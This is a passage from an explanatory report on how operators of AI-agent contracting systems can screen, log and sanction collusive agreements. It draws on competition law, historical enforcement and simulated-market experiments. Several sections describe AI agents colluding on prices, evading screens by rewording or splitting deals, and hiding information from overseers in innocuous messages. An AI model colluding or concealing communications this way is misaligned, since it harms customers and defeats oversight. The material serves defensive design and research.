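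The rule protects suppliers and workers as well as customers. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* reports that in 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating their negotiating positions to push down a benchmark price. By mid-2026, sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages. AI purchasing agents could make the same kind of agreement. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several buyers' agents settle on the most they will pay suppliers. The Commission also fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for, among other things, agreeing not to poach each other's staff. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes this case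 in a review of remedies for collusion.

Authorities judge most other agreements between competitors by their effects. US courts do this under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Joint research and joint purchasing usually fall under this rule. The firms' size matters a good deal, since two small firms can rarely raise prices by working together. In guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. This "safety zone" didn't cover naked price-fixing. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies invited comments in February 2026 on what should replace the guidelines, and pricing algorithms were among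 the topics.

A restriction that would be illegal by itself may be lawful as part of a legitimate project, in which case lawyers call it an *ancillary restraint*. A and B might agree that neither will open another depot nearby for two years, because otherwise neither would risk investing in the shared one. A clause fixing their delivery prices wouldn't qualify merely because it appeared in the same contract. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* summarises a response to the agencies in which eleven US states and the District of Columbia argued that a restraint must be subordinate to the project and reasonably necessary to achieve its purpose.

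Article 101(3) of the EU treaty also exempts agreements that restrict competition if they meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the parties must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

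Suppose A and B put the depot and the price floor into one contract and argue that the high prices pay for the depot's upkeep. Other hauliers gain 2 and customers lose 12, so outsiders are 10 worse off overall, and customers get no fair share of the benefits. Even if the depot were worth 15 to other hauliers, the price floor would fail the indispensability test, because the firms can pay for upkeep without it. An operator should apply the same test to each restrictive clause by asking whether the project would still work without it.

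The exemption is harder to apply when an agreement benefits one group and burdens another. If competing AI companies agreed to delay new capabilities for safety reasons, their customers would wait longer and everyone else might be safer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts asked about this case opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Since experts would welcome guidance on such a case, an automated screen shouldn't decide it alone.

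These categories cover only harm to competition. Other rules are needed to protect residents who lose sleep, and the operator has to list those rules separately.

### What regulators say about collusion between agents

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) uses four scenarios that the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke developed:

- Rivals agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two poster sellers on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their pricing software accordingly.
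- Rivals share sensitive information through a common algorithm or data hub, which may also recommend prices.
- Each firm uses software that reacts predictably, for example by following a price leader and punishing price cuts.
- AI systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate although nobody intended it.

The UK's cartel prohibition clearly applies to the poster sellers. It applies to predictable software only if the firms' conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", but the CMA can remedy problems through market investigations without proving that the firms had an understanding. A binding contract between agents removes much of the doubt about whether the prohibition applies, because it is a written agreement. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which firms can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set their prices.

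An operator should worry about becoming the data hub itself, because it may want current prices from several competitors to screen a price contract properly. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two US appeals courts have recently decided claims about pricing algorithms by asking whether the software pools competitors' non-public information. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official similarly advised companies to know what data go into a pricing tool and where its outputs go.

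The operator should therefore keep competitors' live data inside the screen and show the parties only the screen's decision. If the operator has to publish market figures, an old US safe harbour is a reasonable model. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies used to tolerate information exchanges if a third party managed them and the data were more than three months old and came from at least five participants. The safe harbour no longer applies, but its conditions still make it harder for a cartel to detect members who break its agreement.

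France's competition authority published Opinion 26-A-05 on AI agents in July 2026, after a public consultation that drew about 40 contributions. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a summary of the opinion, reports that some contributors warned algorithmic collusion could spread to online shopping if agents began taking part in price negotiations. Shopping agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. Most of the opinion concerns other risks, such as a few large companies controlling access to customers or setting technical standards in their own favour. The authority recommends applying existing law fully and trying non-binding guidance before new rules. The opinion is advisory and doesn't assess whether any company broke competition law, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*.

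Guidance elsewhere also relies on existing law. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* summarises an October 2026 joint statement by the UK regulators in the DRCF on how their current rules apply to personal agents. In another paper, the CMA tells businesses to train agents to reflect competition law and to monitor the agents' behaviour. For pricing tools built on language models, it suggests explicit instructions against collusion and tests with differently worded prompts. Zeng and Rudzicz's results, which changed sharply with the wording of an offer, support such tests. Singapore's competition authority has gone further and, according to Bristows, offers businesses a toolkit for checking whether their models comply by design.

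None of this guidance tells an operator how to decide on a particular contract within seconds. It does provide the questions for a procedure.

### A screening procedure

1. **Identify the parties and their relationship.** The screen traces each agent to the firm behind it and checks whether the firms compete, supply each other or have a common owner. It also looks up their other contracts.
2. **Extract the obligations.** For each clause, the screen records who must do what, which fact triggers a transfer and what conduct the transfer rewards. The price floor might read "a firm whose average invoice falls below $900 pays the other $5,000". The conduct it rewards is keeping invoices above $900.
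3. **Estimate the effects.** The screen predicts what the parties would do with and without the contract, and then what each group of outsiders would gain or lose.
4. **Clear, refer or refuse.** The screen decides the obvious cases and sends the others to a person.

The third step can be fairly simple. Suppose the floor raises the price by $100 a load, and weekly loads fall from 140 to 100. Customers who still buy pay an extra $10,000. Customers valued each of the 40 lost loads at up to $100 more than its old price. If the average was $50, they lose another $2,000, which brings the total to the $12,000 used throughout. Without knowing that average, the screen could still estimate the harm at between $10,000 and $14,000.

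If a contract's effect on prices is unclear, the operator can simulate the market with and without it, much as Tran and Yu copied a market to test for punishment. The result depends on the simulated sellers, because patient ones may keep prices high without any contract, as Keppo and colleagues' sellers did. A price floor would then seem to add little, which is the same problem that made the predictive baseline too lenient. The operator should therefore also compare the contract with a simulated competitive market.

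For the last step, the legal categories suggest these defaults:

| What the screen finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Competitors fix prices, wages, territories or bids, with no joint project | Refuse |
| Competitors run a joint project that includes a restriction on competition | Refer, asking whether the project needs the restriction |
| Competitors with a small market share run a joint project without such a restriction | Clear |
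| A supplier and a customer restrict how either deals with others | Refer if either is large in its market |
| An ordinary sale with no effect on outsiders beyond a lost order | Clear |
| The screen can't tell what an obligation means or whom it affects | Refer |

The depot contract would pass on the third row if the firms are small. If they are large, a reviewer should see that it does not restrict prices or customers, and clear it.

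### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the operator receives 10,000 contracts, of which 100 are harmful. The screen catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 harmful contracts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged contracts are harmful.

In general, if a share $b$ of contracts is harmful, the screen catches a share $s$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the chance that a flagged contract is harmful is

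$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}.$$

The result is low because harmless contracts are so much more common. An operator can raise it in several ways:

| Screen | Contracts flagged | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Catches every harmful contract | 595 | 100 | 17% |
| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| Examines only 1,000 contracts between competitors, 80 of them harmful | 118 | 72 | 61% |

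Catching more harmful contracts barely changes the share. Cutting false alarms helps far more, and so does concentrating on contracts between competitors. But the screen in the last row misses 28 harmful contracts instead of 10, because it never examines 20 of those 28. An operator could check contracts between non-competitors more lightly, looking mainly for clauses like Gildan's.

These figures strongly support referring contracts instead of refusing them automatically. If a reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful contracts among the 585 and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones, the operator refuses about 106 contracts, 81 of them harmful. Another 19 harmful contracts get through. This assumes the reviewer and the screen make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a well-disguised contract may fool both. The reviewer also sees five or six harmless contracts for every harmful one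 and may stop reading carefully, as Anthropic's testers apparently did with approval requests.

The 90% and 5% are assumptions. Language models have done well as checkers in some related tasks, such as Wyse and colleagues' board game and Anthropic's tests of dangerous commands, but neither task required a model to judge how a contract would affect people outside it. The CMA uses AI to look for cartels, including bid-rigging in public contracts. It treats the results as one source of evidence alongside legal and economic analysis, and it doesn't give error rates.

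An operator therefore has to measure its own screen. Besides checking a sample of cleared contracts, it should plant contracts it knows to be harmful, written in many different ways, and count how many the screen misses. A sample alone can easily include no harmful contracts. In the example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged contracts are harmful, so a random sample of 500 would more often than not contain none.

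### How harmful contracts get past a screen

Planted tests will still be easier than real attempts, because colluding parties can learn from each refusal. If each rewording of a price floor has an independent 10% chance of getting through, seven attempts succeed slightly more often than not:

$$1-0.9^7 \approx 0.52.$$

The operator should recognise a resubmitted deal and limit the number of attempts. It should also avoid telling the parties exactly which words triggered the refusal, although this will frustrate honest firms.

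Parties can also split a harmful deal into parts that look harmless. Haulier A might subcontract all its northern jobs to haulier B, while B subcontracts all its southern jobs to A under a separate contract. Each contract looks routine because hauliers often subcontract jobs, but the two together divide the market, so the screen has to examine them as one. It can't examine every combination, because 10,000 contracts form nearly 50 million pairs, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 2.5 million false alarms. The screen should combine only contracts that share a party, an owner or a small market.

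When one system screens a contract and another enforces it, ambiguous wording can pass the screen and then be enforced in a harmful way. Suppose two hauliers promise to "maintain orderly conditions in the market". The screen may interpret this as covering parking and opening hours, but a judge model may later fine one of them for cutting its prices. The screen should check the same structured record that the enforcer will apply, and the enforcer should ignore any meaning that isn't in it. Agents can also hide information in harmless-looking text. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather.

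Other harm appears only when many contracts combine. If a town has 50 warehouses and each exclusive lease takes one off the market, 40 leases leave a new haulier only ten to choose from, although no single lease removed more than 2% of the total. EU courts held in *Delimitis*, a 1991 case about a brewery's exclusive contract with a bar, that the assessment must include the effect of similar contracts across the market. A screen can keep a running total of exclusive contracts in each market. But refusing the forty-first lease penalizes the latest applicant, who may well be a newcomer who would add competition. Shortening the exclusive period for everyone's new leases once the total gets high would be fairer.

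The screen also needs data from outside the infrastructure. Say A and B carry 30 of the 100 loads that the operator can see. Their share looks like 30%, but if other hauliers carry another 200 loads elsewhere, it is 10%. The parties will argue for the wider market. If the evidence is inconclusive, the contract should go to a reviewer.

More data are available after a contract takes effect. Idowu and colleagues review studies in which machine-learning programs separate collusive from competitive tenders by the pattern of bids, and some of these programs still work when trained in one country and used in another. They need bids that firms have already made, so an operator could use them to recheck contracts it has cleared but not to judge a new market. Idowu and colleagues also warn that the line between harmful collusion and useful coordination depends on context, which current detection programs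 handle poorly.

### Europe's experience of advance review

The European Economic Community tried advance review on a large scale. Article 85 of its treaty, now Article 101, prohibited agreements that restrict competition, made them void, and allowed exemptions for beneficial ones. The Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962) allowed only the European Commission to grant exemptions and required firms that wanted one to notify the Commission of their agreement first. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, points out that a court could treat an agreement as void because the firms had not notified the Commission, even if the agreement deserved an exemption.

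Firms responded by notifying almost everything. Four years after the system began, the European Commission had 37,450 cases, according to its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). Each formal exemption required a published notice, consultation with national experts and, by the 1990s, translation into 11 languages. The Commission coped by exempting whole categories of agreement and by sending "comfort letters", which told firms informally that it saw no problem. The letters were quick but didn't bind national courts. By 1999, the Commission was closing more than 90% of notifications informally, and formal decisions made up 6% of the cases it closed.

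Firms hardly ever notified the Commission of the worst agreements, because cartels don't ask for permission. In more than 35 years, the Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Between 1988 and 1998, just 13% of its new cases were investigations it had started itself. An advisory committee had warned in 1961 that paperwork would distract the Commission in this way. As the law firm WilmerHale (2002) explains, some firms also notified agreements merely to suspend or delay investigations by national authorities.

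When the EU was about to grow to 25 countries, the Commission called prior authorisation by a single body "completely unsustainable" in its proposal for a new system (reproduced by EU Monitor). Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004, ended the notification system. An agreement that meets the conditions for exemption is now lawful without a decision, and firms have to judge for themselves whether theirs does. National authorities and courts can also apply the exemption.

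The old system did have benefits. In the early 1960s, some member countries had no competition law, and officials knew little about firms' agreements. The Commission argued that notification gave it this information, kept the rules consistent across countries and let it build up precedents that firms could later rely on. Those four decades of decisions helped make self-assessment practical. WilmerHale expected the loss of advance clearance to matter most in borderline cases, where firms valued certainty. The count of nine prohibitions also understates the effect of notification, since it leaves out any agreements that firms changed or abandoned because the Commission would see them.

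Even in its reform proposal, the Commission wanted to keep advance review for large production joint ventures, because an authority can't easily separate two businesses once they have merged their factories. The same argument applies to a smart contract that nobody can stop after it starts.

An operator of commitment infrastructure could screen contracts faster than the Commission did, since software could read 37,450 of them in a day. But at the rates in the earlier example, the software would refer about 2,200 of those to human reviewers, and the Commission was sending only 150 to 200 comfort letters a year in the late 1990s. Agents can also produce contracts much faster than companies did. The operator will need its own version of the category exemptions, probably templates that agents can use without individual review of each contract.

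Advance review also has more power over cartels that need the operator's enforcement. A European cartel could avoid notifying because it didn't expect a court to enforce its agreement anyway, but a group of selling agents that wants the operator to hold deposits must submit its contract. Most of the agents that Tran and Yu tested could not punish a cheat on their own, so such groups may have a strong reason to seek enforcement. Advance review will do much less against sellers who can police each other or who use a public blockchain.

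Approving agreements by default after a deadline looks riskier with AI agents. Under several of the category exemptions, an agreement that fell outside the standard terms became lawful if the Commission didn't object within six months. If an operator cleared referred contracts the same way, agents could flood the reviewers with harmless contracts so that a harmful one passed at the deadline. Referred contracts between competitors should therefore stay inactive until a reviewer decides on them.

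Notification also gave firms immunity from fines, which the Commission could withdraw but seldom did. An operator should make clearance more conditional by limiting it to the contract as the parties described it and the market as it stood at the time. The operator could then reopen the case if a firm had concealed its prices or if the parties' main rival closed.

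## Logging commitments for regulators and acting on the record

An operator can reopen a case only if it knows what the parties agreed and what they then did, so it needs a log of both. Regulators can also use the log as evidence, but it has little effect unless someone with the power to act on it reads it.

### What to record

For the depot contract, a useful record would look like this:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
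|---|---|
| Parties and principals | Each agent's key and software version, the firm it acts for, and who owns that firm |
| Terms | The exact contract that the escrow service enforces |
| Authority | The mandates or approvals that A and B signed |
| Screening | What the firms told the screen, its decision, and the name of any reviewer |
| Changes | Every amendment, with its date and signatures |
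| Performance | Each firm's weekly payments into the depot's account |
| Payments | Deposits, penalties and refunds, each linked to the clause and the fact that triggered it |

The links in the last row let an investigator work out why money moved. If B pays A $5,000 in week nine, the record should show which upkeep payment B missed.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), that would produce records of this kind. A component outside the agent checks the agent's acts and records who acted, which version of which clause it applied, when, and whether it allowed the act, blocked it, or referred it to a person or another system. Because these records don't depend on the agent, they remain even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds.

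Idowu and colleagues would go further and log the messages between agents, their bids and prices, and what they read from or write to memory. This would help with sellers who keep prices high without a contract. But a marketplace operator can log only what passes through its own system, so it can't inspect the memory of an agent that runs on firm A's computers unless A agrees.

### How a hash-linked log exposes tampering

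A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code called a digest. The same data always give the same digest. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find different data that match it. In a hash-linked log, the digest of each entry also depends on the digest before it:

$$d_i = H(d_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. Suppose entry 40 records that B missed an upkeep payment, and B bribes one of the operator's staff to delete it. Every digest from the fortieth onwards changes. Anyone who kept a later digest from before the deletion can see that the log no longer matches it.

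The operator could still rewrite the log and recalculate all the digests. To rule this out, the operator has to regularly send the latest digest to outsiders, such as the parties and a regulator. They should also compare the digests they receive, because a dishonest operator could show A one log and the regulator another.

A digest can reveal the contents of a simple entry. If B suspects that an entry reads "A's limit is $5,000", it can calculate the digest of that sentence and check for a match. Adding a secret random number to each entry prevents this. AULA's registry does this when it stores the digest of a signed contract, so the parties can prove what they signed without revealing the terms.

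Hash-linking can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the depot's account shows a payment that never arrived, the log preserves the mistake. Hash-linking also can't reveal an agreement that nobody logged, a limit that matters most for collusion. A and B could log an honest depot contract and fix their prices by telephone, or enforce the price floor on a public blockchain.

An operator can require principals to declare any related agreements and confirm that they have no others. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar requirement in public procurement, where bidders certify that they haven't consulted their competitors. The certificate makes it easier to prosecute bidders who are later found to have lied, though it doesn't stop them from talking to each other.

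### Identity, retention and access

A record of misconduct does little good if the offender can return under another name. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction could release a "Model A.1" that differs by 1%. The operator should therefore attach the history to the firm behind the agent. AULA would register every copy under the agent that made it, so that cancelling that agent's authority also cancels the copy's. The operator should also record the software version, because many firms may use the same model and share its faults.

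How long to keep the log depends on how long harm takes to surface. Customers who overpaid may not find out for years, so the operator should keep terms, approvals and payments well beyond the end of the contract. The operator could delete agents' conversations sooner because they contain more private information. If the log entry contains only a digest of the conversation, deleting the text leaves the chain intact.

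Each reader needs a different part of the log:

| Reader | What it should be able to read |
|---|---|
| A principal | Everything about its own contracts, including its agent's messages |
| The other party | The shared terms, performance and payments, but not the principal's limits |
| The operator's investigators | The full record of a contract under investigation, with a log of who opened it |
| A competition authority | The same, on a lawful request |
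| The public | How many contracts and sanctions there were, but no firm's prices |

AULA's rules for access follow those for aircraft recorders. A flight data recorder captures readings such as speed, while a cockpit voice recorder captures conversations and has stronger legal protection. AULA keeps a digest of each message in the ordinary record. If the parties choose to keep the full messages, AULA encrypts them, and people can open them only on the contract's terms. A cartel would choose terms that let nobody open them, so the operator should give its investigators a minimum right of access that the parties can't remove.

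### What happened when Denmark published concrete prices

A fully public log would let customers and journalists look for cartels themselves, but it would also let cartel members check on each other. Denmark's competition authority discovered this danger in the 1990s when it published ready-mixed concrete prices. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studies the case.

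Danish concrete firms published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25% to 31%. The authority believed that buyers would get better deals if they knew what others really paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's prices for two grades of concrete. The first figures appeared in April 1994.

Between January and October 1994 the average price rose 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. Around the city of Aarhus, prices jumped 20% to 25% between April and July. Prices there had varied by up to 30% around the average, but by late 1995 the largest discounts had disappeared and prices varied by only 2% to 4%.

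Albaek and colleagues considered other causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Demand was recovering | Output rose almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level |
| Firms ran out of capacity | In 1987, when output was over 50% higher, plants ran at about 41% of capacity and delivery lorries at 62% |
| Costs rose | Cement became cheaper, and wages and energy prices hardly moved |

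Regional differences also suggest that publication raised prices. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants probably faced little competition even before publication.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing, and no data on each firm's costs. The authority concluded that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen, and it stopped publishing in December 1996.

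The firms could have tried to share prices through their trade association, but a firm secretly giving discounts would have had a reason to lie. The authority solved that problem by collecting real invoices. A public, tamper-evident log of agents' contracts would be an even better source than invoices. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that found freight rates rose after Congress made American railways disclose their contract terms.

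Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) point out in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that openness can still help buyers, and that economists disagree about its overall effect. An operator can get some of the benefit by giving each customer its own quotes without publishing every seller's prices.

### What compulsory filing achieved for drug patents

A regulator can read contracts that competitors can't. Since 2004, under a law passed in 2003, drug companies in the United States have had to file settlements of patent disputes over generic drugs with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a patented drug often challenges the patent in court, and the two companies may settle. In some settlements, the patent holder pays the challenger, which agrees to stay off the market for a time. The companies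 share the monopoly profits, and patients pay more for the drug.

The table gives yearly counts from the FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission under the Medicare Prescription Drug* report for 2021. The last column leaves out deals in which the only payment was less than $7 million in legal fees.

| Fiscal year | All final settlements | Delay and payment | Delay and payment, without small legal fees |
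|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2008 | 66 | 16 | 15 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2015 | 170 | 14 | 5 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

Filing was compulsory throughout, yet the number of deals in the last column rose from 3 in 2005 to 33 in 2012. Settlements of all kinds were becoming more common, and these deals fell from 46% of all settlements in 2006 to 15% in 2010 before rising to 24% in 2012. Filing may have discouraged some of these deals, but it didn't stop companies from making them. The FTC could read the deals, but it was losing its early cases against them in the lower courts.

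In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that such payments can break competition law. Courts now judge these deals under the rule of reason, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent-Antitrust* explains. By 2016 only one deal remained in the last column. According to the Center for Biosimilars, the FTC's chairman at the time, Joe Simons, credited the ruling.

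*Actavis* can't explain the whole fall, because the count had already dropped from 33 to 15 by the end of fiscal 2013, only three months after the ruling. Troutman's *FTC Report Tallies Hatch-Waxman Settlements for FY2013* notes that fiscal 2013 was also the first full year after an appeals court ruling in *K-Dur*, which left the appeals courts divided over how to judge these deals. Companies may have grown cautious after that ruling, or while they waited for the Supreme Court. Either way, the deals declined when the legal risk increased, nearly a decade after filing began.

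Filing still mattered, because it showed the FTC which deals to challenge. American Pharmaceutical Review credits the filing law with making the FTC's prosecutions possible. Filing also showed the FTC how companies adapted after *Actavis*, when large cash payments gave way to terms that might have the same effect. Between 2018 and 2021, the FTC counted 23 agreements that limited how much of a drug the generic company could sell. If the limit is tight, neither company has much reason to cut its price. Since October 2018, companies have also had to file any other agreement they make with each other within 30 days of the settlement, which makes it harder to put the payment in a separate contract.

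The FTC needs facts about the market as well as a deal's text to tell whether the deal is unlawful, so its yearly reports describe the terms without judging them. It also warns companies that its silence about an agreement doesn't mean approval. An operator should attach the same warning to its log, because otherwise a cartel could treat months without a complaint as permission.

### What the EU AI Act requires

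As of December 2026, the EU AI Act does not yet require anyone to log what AI agents agree to. Its main logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and life insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

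Other parts of the Act already require suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Neither duty would give a regulator a record of the depot contract. Even after 2027, an agent that negotiates haulage contracts will probably not count as high-risk, so an operator has to make logging a condition of membership.

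### Automatic sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested software that monitors a market and automatically punishes suspicious behaviour. The market had two firms and two products. In each round, each firm's language-model agent decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The agents aimed to maximise long-run profit. They could see up to 30 past rounds and keep notes, but they couldn't message each other.

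Firms in such a market can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, in which each firm chooses its best output given what the other makes. They then graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

They ran the market under three sets of rules:

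- With no governance, the agents simply pursued profit.
- With a written prohibition, each agent's instructions banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, but nothing happened to agents that disobeyed.
- With automatic sanctions, a detector monitored the market and a separate program imposed penalties under published rules. It recorded every action in an append-only log.

The detector used fixed thresholds, not a language model. It looked for firms changing output together, output staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. A suspected firm first got a warning. If the pattern continued, it paid a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. In the worst cases the program suspended the firm from the market for a few rounds. A firm could return to good standing by behaving competitively. Both agents could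 see each firm's status in every round.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six configurations. Each configuration ran 15 times under each set of rules, for 90 runs per set.

| Result | No governance | Written prohibition | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
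| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average grade in all six configurations. The written prohibition lowered the grade for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

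This is good evidence that agents that ignore a written rule do respond to penalties. It is weaker evidence that customers gained, because the detector monitored the same measures, specialisation and dominance, that the researchers used to grade collusion. An agent could improve its grade by making a little of both products while keeping total output low. Profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that. The results also don't show how many fines went to firms that were competing honestly.

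The agents in this market also had no contracts, deposits or other way to bind each other, so the experiment can't show whether sanctions would break up a cartel that uses escrow. It doesn't separate the effect of the log from that of the fines and status notices either.

### How large a sanction must be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a simple condition for deterrence. If $p$ is the chance of a sanction, $S$ its size and $g$ the gain from colluding, then colluding doesn't pay when

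$$pS \ge g.$$

Under the price floor, each firm earns 10 a week instead of 6, so $g$ is 4. A fine of 35% of profit takes 3.5, which wouldn't deter the firms even if the operator caught them every week. A 75% fine deters them if the operator catches them in at least 53% of weeks, and a 100% fine deters them if it catches them in at least 40%.

A log allows much larger fines because it shows when the conduct began. If the operator discovers the price floor after 20 weeks, each firm has already gained 80. Taking one week's profit would still leave each firm with 70. If the operator had only a 50% chance of finding out, the fine has to be at least 160 to offset the gain on average. The operator can collect that much only if it holds a large deposit or can pursue the firm in court.

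Idowu and colleagues sort human remedies for collusion into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and they look for an AI counterpart to each. For non-monetary sanctions, they suggest lowering an agent's reputation score, cutting off its messages or tools, limiting whom it may deal with, or banning it temporarily or permanently. They would match the response to the strength of the evidence, with closer scrutiny after a weak warning sign and penalties only when the operator is confident. They also recommend that the team building the agents not set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

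### Freezing and voiding a contract

A harmful contract may keep working during an investigation. The operator can stop it by freezing the escrow, if the operator has kept the power to do so. With a smart contract, this requires a pause function from the start.

A freeze could also damage an honest contract, because firms may stop paying for the depot if nobody enforces the penalty. The operator can reduce this risk by holding the money while continuing to record what each firm owes. If it clears the contract, it collects the penalties that fell due during the freeze. If the firms believe the operator will clear the contract with probability $r$, a penalty of $T$ has the same effect as a certain penalty of $rT$.

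Suppose $T$ is 5. Firms with an honest depot contract might expect a 90% chance of clearance, so their expected penalty is 4.5. Because this is above 4, each firm still does better by paying for upkeep. Firms with a price floor might expect only a 20% chance, so their expected penalty is 1. Because this is below 2, both would undercut in a one-week calculation. The freeze therefore breaks up the cartel before the investigation ends and leaves the depot working. This result depends on the firms judging their chances well, and a slow or unpredictable investigation would weaken honest contracts too.

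If the investigation finds collusion, the operator can void the contract, treating it as if it had never existed. Voiding removes the penalty that held the cartel together, but it doesn't take back what the members gained, so the operator needs to fine them as well. If only one clause is harmful, the operator should void only that clause. If the collusion harmed a principal whose agent took a bribe, the principal should decide whether to void the contract, because it may prefer to keep the deal and claim compensation.

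A firm that regrets a contract may call it collusive just to get out of it. The operator should therefore void a contract only on evidence of collusion, and should still charge the accuser for any breach if the accusation fails.

### Paying the first party to report

The parties to a secret agreement know the most about it. Competition authorities exploit this by offering leniency, which lets the first cartel member to confess escape punishment. In a European truck cartel cited by Idowu and colleagues, the European Commission fined the group €2.93 billion, but the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

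*Breaking the Secret* proposes a stronger version for AI agents. Every agent leaves a deposit when it joins the system. The first agent to report a collusive group with valid evidence gets its own deposit back and receives the others' deposits.

Suppose A and B expect the price floor to last another 26 weeks. Each would gain $G = 4 \times 26 = 104$, or $104,000. Each has left a deposit $D$, and there is a chance $q$ that somebody else will expose the agreement. To keep the calculation simple, assume that this happens either immediately or never. A firm that stays silent then expects

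$$(1-q)G - qD.$$

If the operator offers only leniency, a firm that reports gets 0, since it keeps its deposit but loses the future gains. If it also receives its partner's deposit, it gets $D$. Reporting therefore pays when the deposit exceeds these amounts, in thousands of dollars:

| Chance that somebody else exposes the agreement | Leniency only | Leniency and the partner's deposit |
|---|---|---|
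| 0% | No deposit is enough | 104 |
| 20% | 416 | 69 |
| 50% | 104 | 35 |

Better logs raise $q$, so they reduce the deposit the operator needs. Larger cartels are also easier to break up this way because the reporter collects more deposits. With five members, each gaining 104, a deposit of 26 is enough even if nobody else would expose them.

The deposits can still be a burden. *Breaking the Secret* considers the worst case, in which two agents take all the work in the system, and sets the deposit at half the total profit on that work. If ten agents evenly split 100 jobs that each earn a profit of 1, an honest agent earns 10 but has to deposit 50.

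A cartel can also counter rewards for reporting by having each member deposit an amount $C$, which the member loses if it reports the others. The reward then has to exceed $C$ plus the gains the reporter gives up, and the cartel can always choose a larger $C$. The deposit costs members little, because they get it back if everyone stays silent.

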